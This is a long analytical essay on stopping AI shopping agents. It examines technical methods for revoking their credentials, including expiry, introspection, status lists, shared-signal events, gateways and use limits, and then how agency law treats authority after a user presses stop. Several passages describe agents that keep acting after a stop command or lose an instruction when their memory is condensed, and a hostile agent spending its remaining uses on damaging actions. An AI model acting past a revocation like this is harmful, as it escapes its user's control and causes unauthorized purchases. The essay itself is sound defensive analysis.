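In *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (March 2026), Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, uses a simulation to compare four ways for a credential to end. The simulation measures time in "ticks", which have no fixed length. The agent in the main comparison performs 100 operations per tick, which is 100 a second if a tick is one second and 10,000 a second if it is ten milliseconds.

The simulated agent updates a company's sales records. The simulation revokes the agent's credential at the start and counts every later operation as unauthorized. Parakhin ran each version ten times and got the same count each time because the agent always works at the same rate.

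| How the credential ends | Setting | Calculation | Unauthorized operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It expires | Lifetime of 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| A periodic check finds the revocation ("check-on-use") | Check every 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| The issuer broadcasts the revocation at once | Network delay of 5 ticks | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| It allows a limited number of uses | 50 uses | 50 | 50 |

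The first three results are the rate times the lag. The fourth is the limit that Parakhin chose, because the agent must ask for a new credential after 50 uses and the issuer refuses. Parakhin highlights the 120-fold difference between expiry and the use limit, but that ratio comes from the settings. With a lifetime of 30 ticks, the difference would have been 60-fold, and with a limit of 500 uses, the fourth method would have matched the broadcast. The simulation confirms that the program follows the formulas, but it contains no measurements of real services.

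The settings are not quite consistent either. Parakhin's formula for check-on-use adds the network delay to the time between checks. That delay is set to one tick for check-on-use but five for broadcast. With five ticks in both, check-on-use would have led to 2,800 operations instead of 2,400, which does not change the order of the four methods.

The more durable result is that a faster agent can do more under the first three methods but not under the fourth. If the agent worked ten times as fast, expiry would allow 60,000 unauthorized operations, check-on-use 24,000 and the broadcast 5,000, while the use limit would still allow 50. Parakhin compares this with a human user who makes about one request a second and could make only 60 in a one-minute lag. Sign-in rules that seemed tolerable for people may therefore be much too loose for software.

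The other two scenarios show that the ranking of the methods can change. In one, ten agents at a bank each have a 50% chance of acting in any tick, and permission passes down a chain of three levels. The average number of unauthorized operations was 15 with the broadcast, 30 with expiry, 32 with a limit of 60 uses and 35 with check-on-use. Expiry did slightly better than the use limit here, but it had an advantage because the credentials had only 20 ticks left when the simulation revoked them.

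In the third scenario, an automatic monitor revokes access after five agents begin to act unusually fast. Check-on-use led to about 11 unauthorized operations and the broadcast to 108, whereas the broadcast led to fewer in the main comparison. Expiry led to about 2,950, but the credentials had a lifetime of 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasted only 300, so none expired. A longer run would have produced a higher number.

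Parakhin also acknowledges that a use limit caps the number of operations an agent performs but not the harm each one does. A hostile agent could use its last 50 operations on the most damaging actions available. A slow agent would also take a long time to reach the limit. At one order every ten minutes, Dana's agent would need more than eight hours to place 50.

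## What can shorten the lag, and at what cost?

For a self-contained token, the lag ends when the token expires or when notice of the revocation reaches the service that accepts the token, whichever comes first. Most remedies make one of these happen sooner. Limits on uses or spending don't shorten the lag, but they cap what the agent can do during it.

### Shorter token lifetimes

The simplest change is to issue tokens that expire sooner. The lag can't exceed a token's lifetime, and the services that accept the tokens don't have to change anything. IDPro, an association of identity professionals, considers real-time revocation ideal and treats choosing a token lifetime as necessary for organizations without real-time revocation.

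Shorter token lifetimes mainly burden the authorization server, which must renew tokens more often. If a million agents hold one-hour tokens, the server handles about 280 renewals a second, and with five-minute tokens about 3,300. Shorter lifetimes also make outages more disruptive. Roughly five in six agents with one-hour tokens would get through a ten-minute outage without needing a renewal, but every agent with five-minute tokens would lose access before it ended.

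Short-lived access tokens do little to limit an agent that nobody has told to stop, because the platform can keep renewing a five-minute token for months. The user's original approval therefore needs an end date too.

### Checking with the authorization server

The accepting service can check the token with the authorization server at every request instead of waiting for it to expire, using the introspection query Richer defined in 2015. If the service does not cache the answers, a revocation takes effect at the next request. A request that has already passed the check still goes through. Bucci regards this race between a request and the revocation of its token as unavoidable in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation.

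In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a proposal from Accenture Labs, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) consider the delay from each check acceptable in most cases. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters to a shopper, but it would halve the pace of a software agent that sends ten requests a second, one after another.

The accepting service also comes to depend on the authorization server. If the server goes down, the service must either refuse every request or continue without checking. According to Bucci, most systems continue. Bucci argues that they should refuse unless someone has explicitly justified an exception, such as emergency access to a safety-critical system. A service that continues will accept revoked tokens until the server recovers or the tokens expire. (Whether a merchant that could have checked a token, but didn't,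 can hold the principal to an order is a separate legal question.)

### Published status lists

A service can download the status of many tokens at once instead of sending a query for every request. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes how. The issuer assigns each token a position in a list of bits. The bit at that position is 0 while the token is valid and 1 after the issuer revokes it. The issuer compresses, signs and publishes the list, and each token contains the list's address and the token's position in it. At one bit each, the statuses of a million tokens take up 125 kilobytes before compression, and much less afterwards if the issuer has revoked only a few.

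The lag depends on how often the issuer publishes its list and how long the service keeps its copy. Suppose Dana's authorization server publishes a list every five minutes, including at 13:59 and 14:04. She presses stop at 14:00, so the 14:04 list is the first to show it. A service that downloaded the old list at 14:03 and keeps it for five minutes will see the change at 14:08. Looker and colleagues recommend this caching method because it spreads out the downloads. For critical uses, they describe another method, in which the service downloads a new list as soon as it is due, here at 14:04. Either method would have stopped the 14:12 order for $600.

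In the worst case, the recommended method leaves a lag of almost twice the publishing interval. The issuer can set an expiry time after which nobody may rely on a list, but otherwise the service decides how often to fetch a new one. In return for this lag, the service can keep working through a short outage, and the issuer doesn't learn which token the service is checking, whereas with introspection it would.

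By November 2026 the draft had reached the RFC Editor, which prepares internet standards for publication, and was in its first edit. The specifications for the European Union's digital identity wallet refer to it. Stopping shopping agents is a different use, and would require merchants' systems to download the lists too.

### Events sent between companies

With the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, the company that records a revocation sends a message to the companies that need to know, over a stream it has already set up with each of them. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the event types, including "session revoked". The remaining lag is the time the message takes to arrive and the receiver takes to act on it, which South describes as near real time.

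A receiver can act only if it has joined the stream and its systems are running. Parakhin points out that an authorization server that waits for every recipient to confirm may wait indefinitely for one that is offline. If the server stops waiting, that recipient may still accept the token. The receiver also decides how to respond to an event. South describes a related protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, that lets an identity provider send a direct instruction to end a user's session.

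The OpenID Foundation approved the framework and CAEP as final specifications in September 2025. Companies first tested their products against the final versions that October (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025). *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) sets out the details that one company's sender needs to work with another's receiver, but it is not final. It went out for public review in July 2026, and in September the working group decided to revise it and start again, with reviews of 15 and then 60 days (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

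The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF Supports National Strategy on Fraud and Scam Prevention* names Apple, Google, Cisco, SailPoint and Okta as companies already deploying Shared Signals. An ordinary online shop would still have to connect to these large technology and identity companies or to the agent platform. Government guidance may help a little. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, finalized guidelines on protecting tokens in September. They include recommendations on revocation (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*), but they are meant for federal agencies and cloud providers.

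### Revoking all of a user's tokens

Under the ordinary revocation standard, only the application that received a token can ask the server to revoke it. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting an outside party, such as a security tool or a company's identity provider, ask an authorization server to revoke all of one user's tokens. The outside party proves its identity and sends an identifier for the user, such as an email address. The server must then revoke the user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new ones.

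Parecki's proposal removes the need to find each credential, but it may not shorten the lag for access tokens. The server "should" invalidate them, but Parecki makes this optional because it may be too difficult with self-contained tokens. The success reply, code 204, means only that revocation has begun. The server can optionally send a "session revoked" event when it has finished.

Using this method to stop one shopping agent would also force Dana to sign in again on all her devices, and anyone who could send false requests could keep locking her out. Parecki therefore recommends strictly limiting who may send requests and for which users. The draft has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes these standards, and it expired on 28 August 2026 without a newer version.

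### A gateway in front of every service

If a company sends all its agents' requests through a gateway such as Okta's, a revocation has to reach only the gateway, and the services behind it need no changes. South recommends separating the component that intercepts requests from the one that decides whether to allow them, so that the company can manage its rules centrally. If the gateway checks current records for each request, the remaining lag is about the time one request takes.

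A gateway can also compensate for a service that is slow to revoke keys. South describes a gateway that takes a modern token from the agent and exchanges it for the simple API key that an older service expects. If the agent never has the key, it matters much less that a deleted Google key can work for another 23 minutes. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a similar separation inside the agent's own system, where a "credential wallet" holds the keys and keeps them from the language model.

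The gateway adds a step to every request, and if it fails, every agent stops. It also controls only the traffic that passes through it. An agent that operates a browser can bypass controls built for programs' requests, and one that has Dana's card number can type it into any shop's checkout page. To be effective, the gateway would have to hold the card details itself, and the network would have to block other routes. An employer can arrange this on its own machines more easily than a consumer can at home.

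### Limits on uses and money

If a credential allows *n* uses and the agent has made *k* of them when the user presses stop, the agent can make at most *n* − *k* more before it has to ask for a new credential. A faster agent only reaches that limit sooner. Parakhin contrasts this limit with a rate limit, which slows an agent down but leaves its credential working.

The main drawback of limiting a credential's uses is that the agent must keep renewing it. If each credential allows 50 uses, the agent must contact the authorization server for 2% of its operations, and if it allows 10, for 10%. Parakhin estimates that below about five uses, the overhead approaches that of notifying everyone at once. The accepting service would also have to count the uses, since a faulty agent might ignore its own count. If several services accepted the same credential, they would have to share one count, because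 otherwise each might allow the full number of uses.

The cap applies to each credential, so the total number of uses allowed grows with the number of sub-agents. An agent that gives each of four sub-agents a ten-use credential allows up to 40 acts, even if the four together work no faster than one did. In the simulated bank, Parakhin found that every credential stayed within its limit but the total still varied widely between runs. Use limits for agents' access tokens are still a proposal, which South suggests because nobody can guarantee that a revocation will reach every system in time.

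A spending limit caps the amount at stake in each act. In an example from Subramanian and Sengupta, a user gives a travel agent, Atlas, a budget of $5,000, and Atlas passes $1,500 of it to a sub-agent that handles flights. Each token records its limit, and the airline can verify that no agent passed on more than it had. At first the agents may only place holds on seats and rooms. They can pay only after the user approves the whole plan, so stopping them during planning would leave some reservations but no charges.

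However, the airline's check can miss overspending that is split across sub-agents. If Atlas gave four sub-agents $1,500 each, every token would pass because each is under $5,000, but together they could spend $6,000. Someone has to keep a running total, which again means checking a central record before each payment.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol can narrow permission to a single purchase. South explains that the user signs an "Intent Mandate" with general instructions and later a "Cart Mandate" for a particular cart. A Cart Mandate that remains after revocation covers only that cart. But for tasks approved in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase meets the Intent Mandate's conditions. Notice of the revocation must therefore still reach whoever verifies the mandates.

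### One purchase a minute

The table compares three of these methods for an agent that makes one purchase a minute and for one that makes 60. It assumes that the authorization server records the stop at once and that the agent renews its credential only when it has to.

| Credential | Purchases after the stop, at 1 a minute | Purchases after the stop, at 60 a minute | Calls to the authorization server per hour, at 1 and at 60 a minute |
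|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token | up to 5, average 2.5 | up to 300, average 150 | 12 and 12 |
| Check at every request | 0, or 1 already past the check | 0, or 1 already past the check | 60 and 3,600 |
| Ten-use credential | up to 10, average about 5 | up to 10, average about 5 | 6 and 360 |

For the slower agent, the ten-use credential is the worst of the three. At $425 a purchase, the average of Dana's two orders, it could cost $4,250, compared with $2,125 for the five-minute token. Both allow the same number of purchases if an agent makes two a minute, and the use limit allows fewer if the agent is faster than that. An issuer can combine them in a credential that expires after five minutes or ten uses, whichever comes first. The slower agent could then make at most five purchases, and the faster one at most ten.

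Checking every request allows the fewest purchases after revocation at either speed. The extra calls seem worthwhile for payments, since a card purchase already involves several messages between companies. For thousands of harmless reads, a short credential lifetime or a use limit is probably enough.

### Agents that work for several principals

Revocation can also disable the wrong agents. Suppose Dana and her husband Sam share a travel account, and each has an agent that may tell the same booking agent to change their reservations. If Dana withdraws her agent's permission to use the booking agent, Sam's agent keeps its permission. A system that cuts off everything downstream of Dana's agent would disable the booking agent for Sam too.

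The opposite error occurs when a chain of permissions crosses company boundaries. If Dana's agent uses a price-comparison agent, which uses an agent at another company, both should lose authority when Dana's agent withdraws its permission. A system that searches only its own company's records would miss the agent at the other company.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking a single link, or "edge", between two agents. Their rule is

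T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where G is the network of permissions, e is the link to remove, and reach(G) is the set of agents that some unbroken chain connects to a principal. The backslash means "without". T is therefore the set of agents that had authority before the link went and have none afterwards. The rule applies to one permission at a time, so Sam's approval to change reservations would not let the booking agent keep using Dana's card.

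When several people withdraw authority at once, a system must remove all the withdrawn links before checking which agents remain connected. If Dana and Sam withdraw together, for example, removing either link alone leaves the booking agent with authority from the other, so a system that calculated the two effects separately would cut off nobody. In almost 40,000 tests on random networks, separate calculations missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

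Liu and colleagues also recorded 500 runs of agent workflows built with LangGraph, a common toolkit, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals of single links. Their rule identified the right agents every time. Cutting off everything downstream was right in 36% of cases, and searching one company's records was right in 49%. Because they wrote the workflows themselves and defined the right answer by their own rule, these percentages show that the simpler rules can fail but don't measure how often they fail in practice.

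The method requires companies to sign each permission and recognize one another's signing keys. Verifying a revocation took about 46 milliseconds for a network of 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for one of 2,000, but a service does this once per revocation, not at every request. The rule also assumes that any one principal's approval is enough, so it would be wrong for a joint account that needs both spouses' consent. Some lag remains because the rule determines only who should lose access, and notice of the revocation must still be delivered.

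### Beyond the reach of revocation

None of these methods can take back data an agent has already read. Parakhin notes that an agent that has read 50 records keeps their contents after losing its credential. The platform can delete its own copies, but the agent may already have put the information in an email or passed it to another company's agent. The only sure protection is to give the agent less data.

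A user or platform can't force an outside company to check for revocations. The company chooses whether to download a status list, subscribe to a stream of revocation events, or refuse requests when it can't check a credential's status.

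## When does the agent's actual authority end?

Dana withdrew her permission when she pressed stop at 14:00, but under American agency law an agent's authority does not end until the agent has notice of the withdrawal. Software cannot have notice in the legal sense, so a court would first have to decide whether Dana has an agent and, if so, who it is.

### Revocation and notice

Section 3.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement lists the events that can end actual authority. They include death, a principal's loss of capacity, agreement, changed circumstances, renunciation by the agent and revocation by the principal.

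Section 3.10 governs revocation. The principal revokes by a "manifestation" to the agent, meaning words or conduct that express the decision, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. The principal can do this despite any earlier agreement. A homeowner who promised a broker six months may owe damages for ending the arrangement after two, but the broker's authority still ends. A platform's terms of service therefore could not make Dana's permission irrevocable. (There is an exception for powers given as security, such as a lender's power to sell property that backs a loan, but a shopping agent has no such stake.)

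Suppose Dana employed a human shopper, Ruth, instead of an AI agent. If Ruth answers Dana's call at 14:00, the $600 order at 14:12 and the $250 order at 14:25 are both unauthorized, even though Ruth still has the card number. If Ruth has no notice until 14:20, only the second order is unauthorized. The same notice rule applies when an individual principal dies, so an agent's authority can briefly continue after the death.

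Under section 3.09, authority can also end without any message from the principal. It ends when the principal and agent agreed it would, or when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. If Dana sent Ruth to buy a party gift, Ruth's authority would probably end when she heard that the hosts had cancelled the party.

### Why software cannot have notice

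Comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrumentality of its user. DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (its lead drafter), explains why in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. Only a "person" can be a principal or an agent, and a person must be able to hold rights and owe obligations. Companies and governments qualify, but a ship does not, even though maritime law sometimes lets people sue one. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, agrees and considers "electronic agent", a term some statutes use for such programs, an oxymoron.

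Section 3.10 therefore does not work if the only "agent" is a program. A stop command may change the program's stored instructions, but it gives no person notice. If the law recognized some programs as agents, as Powell proposes, courts would have to decide whether a program has notice when a message arrives or only when the model processes it. The OpenClaw agent that lost an instruction when it condensed its memory would be a hard case.

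Under existing law a court has two main options. It can treat the software as Dana's tool, in which case she has no agent to notify, or it can treat the platform as her agent. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz considers responsibility for AI agents' acts unsettled in the United States.

### If the software is Dana's tool

On this view, the AI agent has no authority for Dana to revoke. The question is whether the $600 order was her own act, as it would have been if she had typed it herself. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in ways that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user under agency law are the same as with any other faulty equipment. The user cannot compare the program to an employee who has left their work to pursue their own business.

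Desai and Riedl support this view. They use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, such as agents exceeding their instructions, but think applying it directly to software is a mistake. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) makes more use of agency law, both to diagnose problems with AI agents and to suggest principles for regulating them. Even so, Kolt doubts that the usual ways of disciplining human agents will work on systems that act so quickly and make decisions people cannot interpret.

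The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every American state has enacted, also treats the program as a tool. Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what either program was doing. According to the official commentary, the intention a contract requires comes from how people program and use the machine. Under section 9, an electronic order is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and anyone can prove this by any means, including evidence from a security procedure. In the commentary's example, a company's computer sends a purchase order when stock runs low, and the order is the company's, just as if an employee had typed it with permission.

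A merchant would argue that Dana's case is the same. She set up the agent, gave it her card details and let it choose purchases without asking her. It did this at 14:12 and 14:25, using a valid token.

Dana would reply that she was no longer using the agent by then. The company in the example could have unplugged its computer, but her agent ran on the platform's machines and she could only ask the platform to halt it. Under Section 9, the effect of an order also depends on the circumstances when it was created, and those included her stop command. The commentary refers both to the person who operates a machine and to the person who programs it, and after 14:00 both descriptions fit the platform better than Dana.

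I think the merchant has the stronger argument for both orders, since Dana chose the tool and the merchant could not see that she had tried to switch it off. But the Act does not expressly cover this situation, and a court could reasonably decide the other way. The Act's rule on mistakes would not help Dana much. It lets an individual cancel an order made by mistake on a website that offered no chance to correct it, but only if the individual made the mistake. An error by the individual's software falls under the ordinary law of mistake.

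Treating the software as a tool is simple, and outsiders do not have to investigate the relationship between a user and a technology company. But under this approach, pressing stop has no definite legal effect. The command is one piece of evidence about whose act the order was, and no rule fixes when the software stops being Dana's tool.

### The international model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024, takes a similar approach. It has legal force only where a legislature enacts it.

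Under Article 7, if the contracting parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated order is, that procedure applies. It might be in the rules of an online marketplace that both have joined, and those rules could provide that orders stop counting as a user's once the marketplace has posted the user's stop command. Without an agreed procedure, the order counts as the act of the person who "uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected result alone does not change that.

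The accompanying guide lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operation and who benefited. These factors conflict in Dana's case, because the platform had more control after 14:00 but the goods were for Dana. UNCITRAL designed the article with systems run by outside companies in mind, but the article doesn't govern agency or the user's claims against such a company, which are left to other rules.

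Article 8, which legislatures may leave out, would sometimes stop a merchant from relying on an unexpected order. Dana would have to meet two conditions: that she could not reasonably have expected the order, and that the merchant knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. She could probably meet the first, unless she knew how long tokens last. She would probably fail the second, because nobody had told the merchant about the stop, and a $600 order from a returning customer would not look odd unless it was out of line with her earlier purchases.

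### If the platform is Dana's agent

A company can be an agent and can have notice. Kleinberger defines agency as a relationship in which one party agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. The agreement can be informal, and neither party needs to be thinking of the legal concept. Many franchise contracts disclaim agency, and courts consider these disclaimers but decide based on the actual relationship. A similar disclaimer in a platform's terms would not settle the matter either. A platform that takes Dana's instructions, chooses merchants and places orders for her may well be her agent.

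*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, defends a version of this view. Its example is a literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI to pitch new authors' books to hundreds of publishers. The author's legal agent is LitAI, which is fully responsible for what the software does. The software cannot be a subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. Software has no assets, and its developers' instructions override the user's.

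The paper's other examples make Dana's position less certain. According to the paper, there is no agency when a coding tool updates a user's blog, because the tool acts under the user's name and not its own. Dana's agent also orders under her name. In another example, a traveler who asks an airline's own AI to book a flight is at most a third party dealing with the airline. By the same reasoning, a shop's AI assistant would not be Dana's agent even if it found her a bargain.

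American courts have offered some support for treating AI suppliers as agents. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies software that screens applicants, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz considers the case significant because a supplier could be directly liable. But the court decided only that the hiring discrimination claims could proceed, not whether a supplier can bind its customers to purchases.

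The main objection to treating the platform as Dana's agent is that she has too little control over it. DeMott describes *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a company gave a website operator $8,000 in sponsorship. The court found no agency because the company had no right to control what the operator published. Dana's subscription likewise gives her no say in how the platform trains or runs its model. But she can tell it what to buy and when to stop. Kleinberger recommends asking whether someone is an agent for a specific purpose. The platform could be Dana's agent for placing orders without being her agent for anything else, and her control over the orders may be enough for that.

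### When a platform has notice

If the platform is Dana's agent, section 3.10 applies normally and her revocation takes effect when the platform has notice. A company usually gets notice through its staff. Under section 5.02 of the Restatement, a notification to an employee counts as notification to the company if the employee has actual or apparent authority to receive it. Under section 5.03, the company also has notice of facts that its employees know or have reason to know, if those facts are material to their duties. Both sections have exceptions for employees who act against the company's interests. The Georgia Code's *Notice to Agent* (2020) contains a broader rule, first enacted in 1863, that notice to an agent about any matter connected with the agency is notice to the principal.

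Notice to an employee authorized to receive it counts as notice to the company, even if the employee never passes it on. In *Western Mutual Insurance Company v. Wood*, a customer told an insurer's representative, Mr. Batty, that she had replaced her car. He replied that he would not inform the company, and he never did. The court held that the company was still bound because it had designated him to receive such information. Likewise, if Dana had called the platform's support line at 14:00, and the clerk had authority to take such calls but forgot to record hers, the platform would still have had notice.

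Dana pressed a button, however, and perhaps no employee ever saw the command. Section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers this situation. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an electronic message counts as received once it meets these conditions:

- It has entered a system that the recipient designated or uses for messages of that type.
- The recipient can retrieve it from that system.
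- It is in a form that the system can process.

The recipient has received the message even if no individual knows about it. The commentary compares this to a letter that the addressee never reads. A message sent with a stop button that the platform built for this purpose easily counts as received, and an instruction typed into the chat where the platform invites users to direct the agent probably does too. An email to the platform's advertising department might not.

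A platform can receive a command later than the user presses the button. If Dana's phone had had no signal until 14:20, the platform would have received her command then. As in Ruth's case, the $600 order would have been authorized and the $250 order would not. In Dana's actual case, the platform received the command at about 14:00.

An automatic reply from the platform's system would also give Dana good evidence that the platform has notice, though poor evidence that an agent has halted. Under section 15, an electronic acknowledgment establishes that a message arrived, but does not by itself establish that its content arrived unchanged.

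Some statutes allow a company more time. Under Maine's partnership law, notice to an organization takes effect for a transaction when it reaches the individual handling that transaction, or when it would have reached them if the organization had used reasonable diligence. Reasonable diligence means maintaining and following reasonable routines for passing on important information. No individual handled Dana's orders, so the rule does not fit well. If a court adapted it, the court would ask how quickly a reasonable platform passes a stop command to its own software. That should take seconds, so 12 minutes would probably be too long.

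A platform might also write its terms so that a stop takes effect only after a delay, such as 24 hours. Section 15 lets parties agree on when a message counts as received, but section 3.10 lets the principal revoke despite any agreement. I doubt that a court would enforce a clause that extended the agent's authority for a day after the platform actually knew of the stop, because it would come close to limiting the power to revoke. A clause that only specifies which button to press seems unobjectionable.

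### Dana's two orders

The table compares the likely results, assuming that the platform received the stop command at 14:00.

| Time | If the software is Dana's tool | If the platform is Dana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00, stop command | Evidence that she has stopped using the tool | Actual authority ends |
| 14:12, $600 order | Probably her act | No actual authority |
| 14:25, $250 order | Probably her act | No actual authority |
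| 14:40, token expires | No direct effect on whose act an order was | No effect, since authority ended at 14:00 |

If the platform is Dana's agent, it sent the requests at 14:12 without actual authority and in breach of its duty, under section 8.09 of the Restatement, to follow her instructions. The merchant may still be able to hold Dana to the orders through apparent authority, which follows different rules.

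Whether software is better described as a tool or an agent may depend on how it runs. OpenClaw ran on Summer Yue's computer, which she could reach and switch off, so "tool" seems right. A hosted service that shops for thousands of customers and receives their instructions on its own servers looks more like an agent. If a court treated it as one, the stop command would have a clear effect. Many products fall between these two because one company's software runs on the user's computer and calls another company's model.

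If the platform hires another company to make the bookings, that company may be a subagent. Under section 3.15, the platform is responsible to Dana for a subagent's conduct. But the other company might argue that its own authority continued until someone told it about the stop command, so a careful platform would pass the command on at once.

### When authority and access end separately

A token can also outlast the agent's authority when nobody presses stop. Suppose Dana asks her agent to buy one birthday present. It buys a suitable one at 13:50, then uses the same token to buy a second at 14:05. If the platform is her agent, section 3.09 would probably have ended its authority at 13:50, because the platform's own records showed that it had bought what she asked for.

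Changed circumstances are a harder case. If the hosts cancel the party by email and the agent can read Dana's inbox, the software may process the message without any employee of the platform knowing about it. Section 5.03 concerns what a company's human or corporate agents know, and the hosts sent the email to Dana, not to the platform. A court might still decide that a platform has reason to know what its software has just read on a customer's behalf, since a platform could otherwise avoid notice by having no employees look.

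Access can also end before authority does. If the token had expired at 14:40 while the agent was still looking for the present Dana wanted, the agent's authority would have continued, because the authorization server sets the expiry time and Dana had communicated nothing new. The platform could use its refresh token or ask her to sign in again. However, if the approval screen had offered "access for one hour" and Dana had accepted, she and the platform would have agreed on when the authority would end, and a new token would not extend it.

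Sometimes a service blocks an agent that the user still wants to use. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity that logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the court reasoned that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The dispute then went to a federal appeals court. Amazon can refuse Comet's requests, but its refusal does not revoke a customer's instruction to find the same goods at another shop.

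## Does a credential that still works bind the principal to a counterparty?

At 14:00 Dana told the platform to stop, but she didn't tell any merchants. If the platform is her agent, its actual authority had already ended when it placed the $600 order at 14:12. The merchant may still be able to hold her to the sale through apparent authority, which depends on what the merchant could reasonably believe. The merchant will point out that the token was genuine and had not expired.

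### How authority outlasts its withdrawal

Under section 3.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. The section sets no time limit. A message from the principal is the obvious way to make that belief unreasonable, but anything else that does so also ends the apparent authority.

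Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879. A husband had let a trader deal with his wife as his agent and then became insane, which ended her actual authority. The trader had no notice of this, and the court held the husband liable for what she then ordered.

Kleinberger calls this "lingering" apparent authority and gives the example of a landlord who fires her resident manager and mails every tenant a letter. The next morning, before the letters arrive, a tenant hands the former manager his rent. The manager still has apparent authority to take it. How long such authority lingers depends on the size of the transaction and how recently the principal did something to support the belief. A merchant that filled a paid order from Dana's agent last week is therefore in a better position than one that last heard from it two years ago, and a $600 order calls for less checking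 than a $60,000 one.

A correction protects the principal only against people it reaches in time. In another of Kleinberger's examples, the owner of a service station tells her mechanics to stop giving regular customers a 10% discount. One mechanic forgets and offers it the next day, and the customer is entitled to it. Like the owner's instruction, which reached only her mechanics, Dana's stop command did not reach a merchant. Her call to the bank at 14:15 did not reach one either.

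According to Kleinberger, the principal should bear the loss because the principal could have prevented the mistake and because trade would suffer if outsiders could not rely on reasonable appearances. The first reason is weaker for Dana than for the landlord, who knew her tenants. Dana's agent chose the merchants, so she may not have known whom to warn, and she had only 12 minutes to do it.

The rule also varies between states. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2356* reproduces a California statute under which a good-faith transaction with an agent binds the principal if the other party had no "actual knowledge" of the revocation. Read literally, this is harsher on Dana than the Restatement, because it would still protect a merchant that should have known of the revocation but didn't.

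In other places the merchant must prove more. *Apparent agency*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, requires a party to show that it justifiably relied on the principal's representation or action and was harmed as a result. According to Kleinberger, many states require such harm, but the Restatement does not.

The difference goes back to a dispute about where the doctrine comes from. On one account, apparent authority is a form of estoppel, which stops people from denying an impression they created once someone has acted on it. On the other, a court reads the principal's conduct as a reasonable outsider would, just as it reads the words of a contract. Barnes and Oldham, in *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority*, argue from English cases of the 18th and 19th centuries that the second account is historically right. For Dana, the choice of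 account matters most in the period between the order and the shipment. If she had warned the merchant at 14:20, before anyone packed the goods, the merchant would have had little harm to support an estoppel, but on the second account the contract already existed.

### Is a token a statement by the principal?

The merchant's belief, even if reasonable, must rest on a manifestation by Dana or one that the law attributes to her. Kleinberger describes a well-dressed salesman who shows a customer a glossy brochure and a printed contract from an insurance company, then takes a $100 deposit. He had made the papers himself and had no connection with the company. The customer has no claim against the company, because it did nothing to support the salesman's story.

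The token is easier to trace to Dana than the brochure is. She approved the agent's access on a page that described it, and the authorization server issued the token because of her approval. A principal's manifestation can also reach a third party through other people. If an art collector tells a secretary to write to an auction house that a broker will bid for the collector, the letter counts as the collector's own statement. The merchant can argue that the token likewise conveyed Dana's approval.

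Earlier orders may help the merchant more. Kleinberger gives an example in which a caretaker repeatedly hires the same roofer and the building's owner pays the bills without comment. The owner cannot refuse the next bill by saying that the caretaker never had authority. An agent's own past statements can also count, if they were true and authorized when the agent made them. Suppose a buyer for a rodeo company truthfully tells a rancher, with the company's authorization, that she may pay up to $2,500 a horse. If the company later cuts her limit to $1,700 without telling the rancher, and she then agrees to pay $2,200, the rancher can hold the company to that price. If Dana's agent presented a valid token for an order in November, while she still wanted it to shop, that could support the merchant's belief in December that the agent had authority.

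The argument that a working credential does not by itself bind the principal starts with *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a decision of the federal court in Massachusetts. CSX sold disused railcars and parts through an arrangement with Albert Arillotta, who used an email address at Recovery Express's domain. *Email address domain name alone not sufficient to cloak agent* (Gelman, 2006) reports that the court held the address alone did not give him apparent authority to bind the company. Judge William Young reasoned that otherwise every employee with a company address, "down to the night watchman", could make the same contracts as the president (Daily Record, 2006).

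Like an email address, a token is something a company issues to let people into a system, and many people with access have no power to buy anything. But a token may list permitted actions, including placing orders, while an email address shows nothing about what its user may do. The decision also concerned an address by itself, and a merchant with a year of paid orders can point to those orders as further evidence.

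Holding a token does not prove that the holder is authorized to use it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), anyone who captures an ordinary OAuth access token can reuse it, because the token is not tied to its holder. Other tokens work only if the holder signs each request with a secret key. These make theft much harder, but they do not enforce a stop command, because the agent Dana is trying to stop is the legitimate holder of the key.

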